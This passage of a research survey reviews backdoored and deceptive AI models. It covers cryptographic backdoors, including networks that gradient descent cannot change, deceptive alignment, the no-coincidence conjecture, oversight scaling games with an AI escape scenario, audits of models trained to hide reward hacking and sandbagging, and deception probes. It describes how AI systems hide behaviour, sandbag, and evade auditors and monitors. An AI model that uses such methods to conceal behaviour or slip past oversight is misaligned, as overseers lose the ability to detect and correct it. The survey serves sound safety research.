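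The bank needs to know how large the deceiver's change can be. A deceiver who expects noise of up to $500 could design a trigger that changes the amount by $5,000. Error-correcting codes can also make a signature backdoor survive noise that is much smaller than the change that activates it. More noise would protect against larger changes but make the scores less accurate, because a $20,000 loan and a $40,000 loan carry different risks.

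Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that noise doesn't help if the deceiver has corrupted a whole neighbourhood of inputs. For example, a model might approve every application that resembles one from a favoured customer, so averaging over similar applications would only average wrong answers. Self-correction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over all possible inputs.

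### Training the model further

A customer may be unable to remove a backdoor by training the network further. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a deceiver can convert any neural network into one that gradient descent never changes, whatever data or measure of error the customer uses. The converted network has one extra layer and a similar number of weights, and it gives the same answer as the original on every input.

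The conversion adds redundancy, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. For example, suppose a network stores the same number three times and uses the median. Changing one copy does not change the median, so gradient descent does not adjust any of the three.

This protects the backdoor but doesn't hide it, because a customer who trained the network further and saw that no weight had changed would have good reason to be suspicious. The theorem is therefore most worrying for customers who fine-tune a model without examining it.

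Other backdoors may survive without this conversion. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor for image classifiers withstood several defences that a customer can apply after training. The experiments covered only those defences, so a different kind of further training might still remove the backdoor.

### Verified training and trusted random numbers

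The bank could also try to keep the backdoor out in the first place. Using interactive proofs for delegated computation, a trainer can show that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. This excludes the signature backdoor, because the agreed algorithm would not have added a signature check. It doesn't exclude the random-feature backdoor unless the bank can also trust the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to ensure this:

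- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them fairly.
- Several servers generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol, much as the two debaters combine their numbers in the debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. At least one server has to be honest.

Proving that the training was correct would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

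Trusted random numbers should also block the 2026 backdoor for deep networks, although this is an inference from how the construction works. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the deceptive trainer differs from an honest one only in how it draws the random matrix for the first layer. If the bank drew that matrix, the trainer could not plant a key in it. The network would still contain collisions, as honest networks do, but finding them would be as hard for the trainer as for anyone else.

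The bank could check this step without a proof. Training leaves the first layer unchanged, so the bank could compare the finished layer with the numbers it supplied. It would still have to verify how the trainer produced the later layers, where a deceiver could plant a different backdoor. Even so, the bank could use an ordinary computer to prevent a backdoor that an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely detect.

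### When the trainer supplies the expertise

Verified training suits a bank that knows exactly which algorithm to run and lacks only the hardware. Many customers also pay for the trainer's expertise and let the trainer choose the data, network design and training method. A proof that the trainer followed its chosen procedure doesn't show that the procedure is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it to future work.

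Kaneko lists the ways a secret rule for recognising triggers can get into a model. The deceiver can use the training labels, specially designed training inputs, the random numbers used in training, or direct changes to the weights. The rule can also depend on a secret that arrives with the input, or on an outside service the model consults. Verified training with trusted random numbers prevents tampering with the random numbers and the weights, but a trainer who supplies the data still controls the labels and the training inputs. Kaneko's theorem limits what a deceiver can hide through the labels, but not through the training inputs.

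Verified training also can't help if honest training produces the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model on its own data with fair random numbers, and the model learns to behave well only when it appears to be under test. Nobody has planted anything, and a proof of correct training would be valid. A repair that used honest training as its canonical source would produce a model no more trustworthy than the honestly trained one.

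Self-correction could still help in principle, because it works the same way whether a deceiver or honest training caused the errors. But it only works if errors are rare and the right answers follow a suitable formula. Those conditions may be realistic for a model that estimates a price from a few measurements, but nobody has such a formula for how an AI assistant should respond to a request.

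## Whether trained models hide behaviour as well as cryptographic constructions do

Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for the possibility that honest training produces a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test. In that case, nobody chose the trigger or holds a key. The backdoor theorems assume a deceiver who hides something on purpose, so they apply to such a model only if ordinary training can produce behaviour that is equally hard to find.

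### Training in the role of the deceiver

ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, one inserted by the training process instead of by a deceiver. The original model is one that always cooperates, and the altered model is one that cooperates only while it seems to be in training. The trigger is any input that suggests training is over, such as a news story more recent than the training data.

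Training seems at first to favour the auditor. In the detection game of Christiano and colleagues, an auditor with unlimited computing power wins if the two models disagree on few enough inputs. ARC argues that training would keep disagreements that rare, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so on some training examples and be corrected.

But the auditor wins that game by relearning the model from examples many times and taking a vote among the results, which works because the trigger is random. In a deceptively aligned model, the trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation. A new model trained on similar examples might become deceptive for the same reasons, in which case a vote among many such models would repeat the error.

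Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences, which examine how a model reaches its answer, to transfer better. If an auditor could identify the part of a network that detects the end of training, the auditor could flag the model whenever that part became active. The researchers admit they have few examples of such defences.

The analogy also leaves out an advantage for the auditor. The auditor in the game sees only the finished product, but a developer can record the training data and every intermediate version of the model. This record might expose a hidden trigger, much as the original key does in the circuit construction, although nobody has proved that it would.

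ARC suggests changing the game to match deceptive alignment more closely. For example, the deceiver could choose its own trigger, provided the trigger met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the deceiver's computing power could be limited. But a deceiver with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

### What gradient descent can learn to hide

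The impossibility theorem for circuits needs only one family of circuits that no efficient auditor can handle. It doesn't show that such circuits are common, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the family in their proof.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* gives a reason to doubt that trained models hide behaviour as well as cryptographic constructions do. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that nearly all cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, where a small change can destroy security. Networks that learn from noisy data can't easily express such arithmetic.

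Parity rules show how gradient descent can fail to learn even a simple rule. Suppose each input has n bits and someone secretly picks a subset of them. The label is 1 if the subset contains an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. A small network can compute this rule if its designer knows the subset, but training has to find the subset from examples.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. For the usual squared error, the secret influences this adjustment only through the correlation between the label and a function g, which describes how the network's output responds to the weight. There are 2ⁿ possible parity rules, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For any g, it follows that

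Σ (correlation of g with each parity rule)² ≤ average of g²,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ rules, and "correlation" means the average of g times the label.

The 2ⁿ rules share the total on the right, so g can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. For n = 100, the typical correlation is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of g. The developer would need around 10³⁰ examples to distinguish a correlation that small from sampling noise, so training provides essentially no information about which positions matter.

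This is a weakness of gradient descent, since the rule is easy to recover by other means. Each example gives an equation, and slightly more than 100 correctly labelled examples are enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination. That method fails if a constant share of the labels are wrong, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the resulting problem. Gradient descent can, however, learn parities of very few bits. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so the training signal for such a small parity is much stronger.

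Kaneko's experiments are consistent with this, since the language models memorised examples of a cryptographic rule without learning to apply it to new inputs. Models therefore probably can't learn a trigger of cryptographic strength from examples through ordinary training.

A deceptive model may not need a cryptographic construction to hide its behaviour. Recognising a test could be an easy skill to learn, and an auditor could still miss the trigger because it might depend on any of so many conditions. But no theorem rules out a better auditor finding this kind of trigger.

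### Hard problems inside ordinary components

The limits of gradient descent restrict what training can add to a network, but not the random numbers that were there from the start. Bogdanov and colleagues find cryptographic hardness in random projection, which their networks use as a first layer. Random projection is a common way to compress data because it roughly preserves the distances between data points.

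Networks that meet the three constraints contain collisions (different inputs with almost the same output) even if nobody planted a backdoor. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find these collisions, so a network can behave unusually on pairs of inputs that no efficient auditor can find. The proof covers matrices whose entries are drawn from a bell curve, but Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result holds more widely.

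This is good evidence that cryptographic hardness can arise without anyone designing it, but much weaker evidence that trained models hide dangerous behaviour. If nobody holds a key, users and attackers can't find the collisions either, and ordinary inputs would almost never collide by chance. Deceptive alignment, by contrast, is worrying because the trigger would occur on its own once people started using the model.

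The other argument for transfer is that researchers can't explain how most trained networks work. ARC finds it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in this informal sense than that it produces the theorem's construction. But the failure of existing methods is a weaker result than the theorem, which rules out every efficient method.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* takes seriously the possibility that a deceiver could obfuscate a model's weights as thoroughly as cryptographers can obfuscate a program. Analysing the finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case, so the post proposes watching training and recording each new structure as it forms. It also acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding such structure.

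### Two causes of the same output

An auditor who watches a model's internal processing still has to tell good reasons for an output from bad ones. Suppose an AI system predicts that cameras will show smiling people after a certain plan. The people might be happy, or someone might have tampered with the cameras. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether an efficient algorithm can always tell which mechanism produced a particular output.

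His best example of a hard case is an old test for prime numbers. The Fermat test takes a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561. Numbers that pass in this way are called Carmichael numbers. A number can therefore pass the test for two quite different reasons, either because it is prime or because its factors have this property.

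The Miller–Rabin test can distinguish composites such as 561 from primes. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

Christiano knew of no case where two mechanisms are clearly distinct but nobody knows an efficient way to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. This was partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so not finding counterexamples is weak evidence.

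His other reason was that a good test may exist that no one can find. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found the stronger tests in the 1970s. Similarly, training might produce a model that predicts what the cameras will show but cannot recognise tampering.

Such a model would not be lying, because it couldn't tell the two cases apart, so asking it for an honest answer would not help. Christiano argues that interpretability and debate would face the same obstacle. People might have to protect the cameras so well that tampering would be harder than achieving the real goal. According to the later ARC post, nobody has yet turned the hope of detecting outputs with the wrong causes into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set the problem aside.

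### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a related belief more precisely, as a conjecture about circuits. It adapts the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation.

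The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from operations that never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads the circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
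- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

For n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

A circuit with property P should therefore have a structure that explains why it has the property. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns final zeros into ones. The advice would describe this structure, and V would check it. Testing random inputs is not enough for large n, because the auditor would have to try about 2ⁿ of them to catch even a typical circuit without the property.

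V may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture allowed no such errors, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies versions where the allowed error rate is as close to 0% as desired, so the conjecture may be close to the claim that NP = coNP.

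Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every polynomial-time verifier either misses some circuit with the property or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Since NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, an unconditional refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Researchers are more likely to find a refutation that depends on an unproven hardness assumption.

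The conjecture may be just as hard to prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025, and it remains open. The informal notes *refuting NCP* predict that the principle will hold for many loosely structured systems but not in general.

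### From random circuits to neural networks

Random circuits differ greatly from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a first step towards closing this gap by looking for networks with random weights that behave like random functions. If random networks don't behave this way, a property that looks like an outrageous coincidence might be quite common among them.

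They find that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent in deep, very wide networks exactly when the activation function, the simple operation each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. ReLU fails this condition because its average is about 0.4, but subtracting that average from each ReLU output makes it meet the condition.

In a very wide network with Dunbar and Aaronson's settings, one layer of ordinary ReLU units raises a correlation of 0.5 between two inputs to about 0.61, and further layers push it towards 1. One layer of shifted ReLU units lowers the same correlation to about 0.43, and further layers push it towards 0. For the shifted version, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property, which is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

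They argue that if the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, while a false conjecture would suggest that AI models contain circuits nobody can explain. Applying either conclusion to trained models requires a further step, because their networks are untrained. For most activation functions, their approximation also requires the network's width to grow exponentially with its depth.

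A proof of the conjecture would show that suitable advice exists, but not that an auditor can find it efficiently. Suppose a deceiver has an efficient method for building circuits that have property P and look random. V can accept the deceiver's random choices as advice, rerun the method and check that it produces the same circuit. This adds no false positives, since every circuit the method builds has the property. But if the deceiver keeps those choices secret, an auditor may be unable to recover them, so the conjecture is compatible with undetectable backdoors.

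Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is much harder than finding the behaviour by training. The difficulty of finding explanations matters more to an auditor than whether they exist, and the history of the Fermat test is a reason for caution.

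### How secure the hardness assumptions are

All claims of computational undetectability depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. AI systems have begun to challenge such assumptions. Guan and colleagues mention two recent AI-discovered results, which they describe as still under review. One is a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the other is a faster algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that depends on the refutation being correct. Even if both are correct, neither alone would break the lattice assumptions behind the backdoors.

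According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hardest logical puzzles with N variables and at most three variables per condition take at least 2^(cN) steps to solve, for some constant c above zero. An algorithm that solved them in 2^(N/log N) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would still be far from polynomial, so one-way functions and hard lattice problems could still exist.

Such an algorithm might not speed up attacks on lattices. Checking a proposed solution to a lattice problem in 1,000 dimensions requires working through a grid of about a million numbers. A direct translation into a logical puzzle would therefore have at least a million variables, and the algorithm would need about 2^50,000 steps to solve it. The best known lattice attacks need roughly 2^300. Refuting the hypothesis would not by itself threaten lattice cryptography, though a much faster algorithm for the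 puzzles could.

An elliptic curve comes with a rule for adding points. Adding a point to itself k times is easy, but recovering k from the result, which is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, is hard for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve it in polynomial time, which is one reason cryptographers have been moving to a different kind of problem, based on lattices. Nobody knows how to turn a solver for the elliptic-curve problem into an attack on lattice-based cryptography.

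A faster algorithm might also have little effect on indistinguishability obfuscation, which the circuit impossibility theorem requires. It could matter more there because the main construction relies partly on elliptic curves, but these are a special kind for which attacks faster than exponential already exist.

An assumption is also more trustworthy if it has survived long study. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) disproved a hypothesis that cryptographers had proposed earlier that year. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied the core idea, and Jin checked and reorganised the proof. Lombardi (2026) also found counterexamples. The hypothesis concerned short proofs for NP statements, so its failure was a setback for auditors rather than deceivers. Lattice problems have withstood decades of study, including intense scrutiny while governments chose new encryption standards,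 although quantum algorithms have made some problems easier on lattices with extra structure.

If the lattice problems behind the backdoors turned out to be easy, an auditor could detect the random-feature backdoor by finding the secret direction in its weights. The backdoor for deep networks would remain statistically hard to detect, but anyone could find collisions without the key, so the key would give its holder no advantage. The signature backdoor would still work as long as some other one-way function existed.

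## How the balance shifts as deceivers and auditors grow more capable

A hardness assumption can fail suddenly, but computing power and the abilities of AI systems grow steadily. Whether this growth helps the deceiver or the auditor depends on how quickly the computation needed to expose a hidden behaviour increases as the deceiver uses more computation to hide it.

### What a thousand times more computing power buys

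Suppose hiding a behaviour behind a secret of n bits takes n steps, and exposing it takes 2ⁿ. An auditor who can run 2⁶⁰ steps can expose secrets of up to 60 bits. With a thousand times more computing power, the auditor can run about 2⁷⁰ steps, a gain of only ten bits. The deceiver can cancel that gain by adding ten bits to the secret, which takes ten more steps. If the deceiver's computing power also grows a thousandfold, its secrets can be a thousand times longer.

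When there is a claim to check, an auditor can exponentially reduce the chance that a lie succeeds by asking more rounds of random questions. Ten more rounds can make a successful lie about a thousand times less likely, however much computing power the liar has.

If hiding and exposing a deception both take polynomial time, the outcome depends on how much compute each side has. Suppose that, for a problem of size n, hiding takes n² steps and exposure takes 50n². The auditor then wins at every size if it has more than 50 times the deceiver's compute, and loses if it has less. If exposure instead takes n³ steps, a deceiver that can run 10¹² steps can choose n = 1,000,000, and the auditor needs 10¹⁸ steps. When the deceiver's compute grows a thousandfold, the auditor's has to grow about 32,000-fold to keep up. An auditor with far more compute could manage that for a while, but not indefinitely.

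More capable AI systems might also discover better algorithms, which can matter more than hardware. An algorithm that exposed an n-bit secret in 2^(n/2) steps would let the auditor expose secrets twice as long, 120 bits instead of 60. But the deceiver could then double the length of its secrets with little extra computation. Longer secrets would stop protecting the deceiver only if the auditor had a much faster algorithm, such as one that runs in polynomial time.

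Many proposals for overseeing AI systems give the auditor less computing power than the system it audits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters much weaker than the model they screen cannot always catch harmful requests.

Nobody has established how much computation an auditor needs to expose deception by a trained model as the model hides it more thoroughly. To find out, researchers would have to measure that computation at several levels of concealment. Most experiments so far record only whether the deceiver or the auditor wins at a few fixed levels of ability.

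### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a model's general ability affects its success at deceiving and at catching deception. They had language models play four games between a deceiver and an overseer:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify the one secret enemy among them through discussion and votes.
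- **Debate.** A judge reads three rounds of argument between two models on opposite sides of a question, then picks the side that seems right.
- **Backdoor Code.** The deceiver alters a Python program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the deceiver chose. The overseer reads the code, without comments, and looks for hidden behaviour.
- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

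In all four, the overseer works only from text and never sees inside the deceiver. Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They also gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. These are Elo ratings, which chess players use too:

Pr[overseer wins] = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400)),

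where D is the deceiver's rating at the game and A is the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

In three of the games, general ability helped overseers more than deceivers. Stronger models played both roles better in Mafia, but improved faster as villagers. In Debate and Wargames, deceivers hardly improved. Deceivers gained more only in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models.

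If deceivers and overseers improved together, these results would favour the overseers in most of the games. But people may have to rely on overseers much weaker than the newest systems. Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability. At that gap, Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

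The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two steps at 36% each would both succeed only 13% of the time.

| Game | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
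|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Deceiver | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

A debate judge who is right 51.7% of the time does barely better than a coin toss, which is far from the guarantees that debate theory gives under its own assumptions. Debate looks much better than the other three games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer who plays the other games at random almost never wins.

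Repetition increases the risk if a single failure is permanent. An overseer that succeeded 95% of the time would have less than a 50% chance of succeeding in 14 rounds in a row.

These percentages are extrapolations, since nobody ran the nested oversight itself. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and they acknowledge that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. The results of Wargames depend heavily on the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which tended to repeat story details. For example, the scientist whom the AI system tried to manipulate was called Dr. Anya Sharma in 12% of the games.

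### Searching for a planted behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the secret aim of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

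Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 target models for it to investigate. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it and by training on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked noticeably better.

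The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always set the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), the agent made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many different openings, the target continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent received the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

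White-box tools sometimes made the results worse because the agent used part of its limited budget on false leads. One tool changed the target's internal activity to make the target more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

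The agent's success depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest targets, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A deceiver who put more effort into concealment could therefore cancel most of an auditor's gains from better tools.

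One of the planted behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

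This model had learned its trigger during training, so the auditor could get it to output the trigger. A signature backdoor would not leak this way, because the model would contain only the public key.

The agent also found it easier to test a guess than to think of the right one, and this usual gap between finding and checking worked against the auditor. Some of the targets cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passes the given tests. For one of these targets, a white-box tool gave the agent a strong clue by pointing to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

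In some respects, the benchmark probably makes auditing look easier than it is. Every target had a planted behaviour and the agent had this information, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. Several behaviours are also visible in ordinary conversation, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. For example, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs through conversation alone.

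### Restoring an ability without detecting its loss

A model sandbags if it deliberately performs below its ability, for instance on a test of whether it could help with a cyberattack. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two performed like a much smaller model on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a secret cue, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditing team.

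The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It had the weights of all five models, plus a small harmless model for comparison. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct solutions.

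| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three on average. After the first phase, the team announced that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger to count as caught.)

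Training worked much better. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution and measured how much its score on that kind of task improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply across many tasks, which showed that it had been sandbagging. The same method would probably have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points on the one task where it had been sandbagging.

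Training on a single example restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers, but it was less reliable as a test for sandbagging. Baobab had never been sandbagging, yet its score on a set of difficult science questions rose by ten percentage points, and the blue team continued to suspect it. The size of an improvement could also mislead. Training raised Oak's score by far more than the 13 points that its secret cue unlocked.

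Someone who wants to know what a model can do may not need to find out which models are sandbagging, because they can train every model this way and measure the result. Like the repairs for backdoored models, this training removes the effect of the deception without detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers for now.

The method needs a correct solution to the right kind of task, because training on other tasks does not expose a model that sandbags as selectively as Oak. In the game, the solutions came from a stronger model. A developer testing the most capable model available would have to get them from people, who may not know how to do the task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a planted password may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals. The training would have no effect on a network built so that gradient descent never changes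 it.

With only ten models and one blue team, the experiment can't establish detection rates. The other five models came from a practice game in which the red team made little effort. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and accused no harmless models. The blue team's results therefore depended heavily on how hard the red team tried.

### Rewriting a story until a classifier changes its verdict

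*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much a deceiver gains by testing lies on the auditor. The auditor was a small language model trained to classify personal stories as truthful or deceptive, which it did with 78% accuracy.

The deceivers were people recruited online and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Each received a story and had up to ten attempts to reverse the classifier's verdict by rewriting the story without changing its meaning. After each attempt, the deceiver saw the classifier's verdict and confidence, but not its inner workings. The researchers analysed 223 series of attempts by people and 278 by Llama.

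| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama made stories sound more truthful regardless of its goal. Part of its success with lies came from rewriting alone. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed the classifier, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when its goal was to fool the classifier.

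The classifier could still partly distinguish true stories from lies after Llama's rewrites. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random true story a higher truthfulness score than a random lie, fell from 0.86 to 0.77 after Llama's rewrites and to 0.59 after the people's, where 0.5 is chance. A stricter cut-off would therefore have caught some of Llama's lies but also rejected more true stories.

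The contest favoured the deceivers because they received feedback after every attempt, while the classifier never learned from the attacks. Pfründer and colleagues also tested only one classifier, and only on stories it had originally classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The classifier assessed how a story was written and never checked facts, so its failures have little bearing on auditors who can demand evidence. But they show how poorly a fixed test can perform when the deceiver can keep trying.

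### Whether one probe catches different kinds of deception

An auditor with white-box access can look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of its words. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while processing text. Researchers train it on examples of the model being honest and deceptive. If every kind of deception produced the same internal pattern, one probe could detect even lies that nobody had anticipated.

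*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using ten sets of examples that included lies told under pressure and concealed abilities. A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set from those designed for particular kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797.

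The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. But probes trained and tested on the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's internal activity evidently differed between honest and deceptive examples, and the auditor's difficulty was knowing what to look for. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. That is sensible for known threats but won't help against a deceiver who picks a different kind.

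Deception doesn't seem to be easier to detect in larger models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, to detect three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, lies told while playing a character, and statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind it was trained on, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The table shows how the probes for two of the models did on the other kinds.

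| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC, 4 billion parameters | AUC, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | Lies in character | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Instructed false answers | Contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Lies in character | Instructed false answers | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Lies in character | Contradicted beliefs | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed false answers | 0.33 | 0.40 |
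| Contradicted beliefs | Lies in character | 0.49 | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.15 is much worse than guessing, because the probe gives the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one 85% of the time. Reversing the scores would make the probe useful, but an auditor would need examples of the new kind of deception to know to do so.

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more distinct inside larger models, but the evidence comes mostly from the largest one. The average AUC over the six combinations rose from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.55 and 0.58 in the next two, then fell to 0.42 in the largest.

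His results on writing style are more encouraging for auditors. Probes trained on ordinary answers did badly when the model wrote like a pirate or in slang, and on the largest model they did no better than chance. After he added four such styles to the training examples, the probes' average AUC on four other styles was 0.983. Probes may therefore seem weak partly because their training examples are too similar.

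The probes may also have been detecting the instruction to lie, which would not be present if a model decided to deceive on its own. In 29–41% of the instructed examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite being told to lie. The two probes he checked separated these examples from honest answers just as well as they separated real lies.

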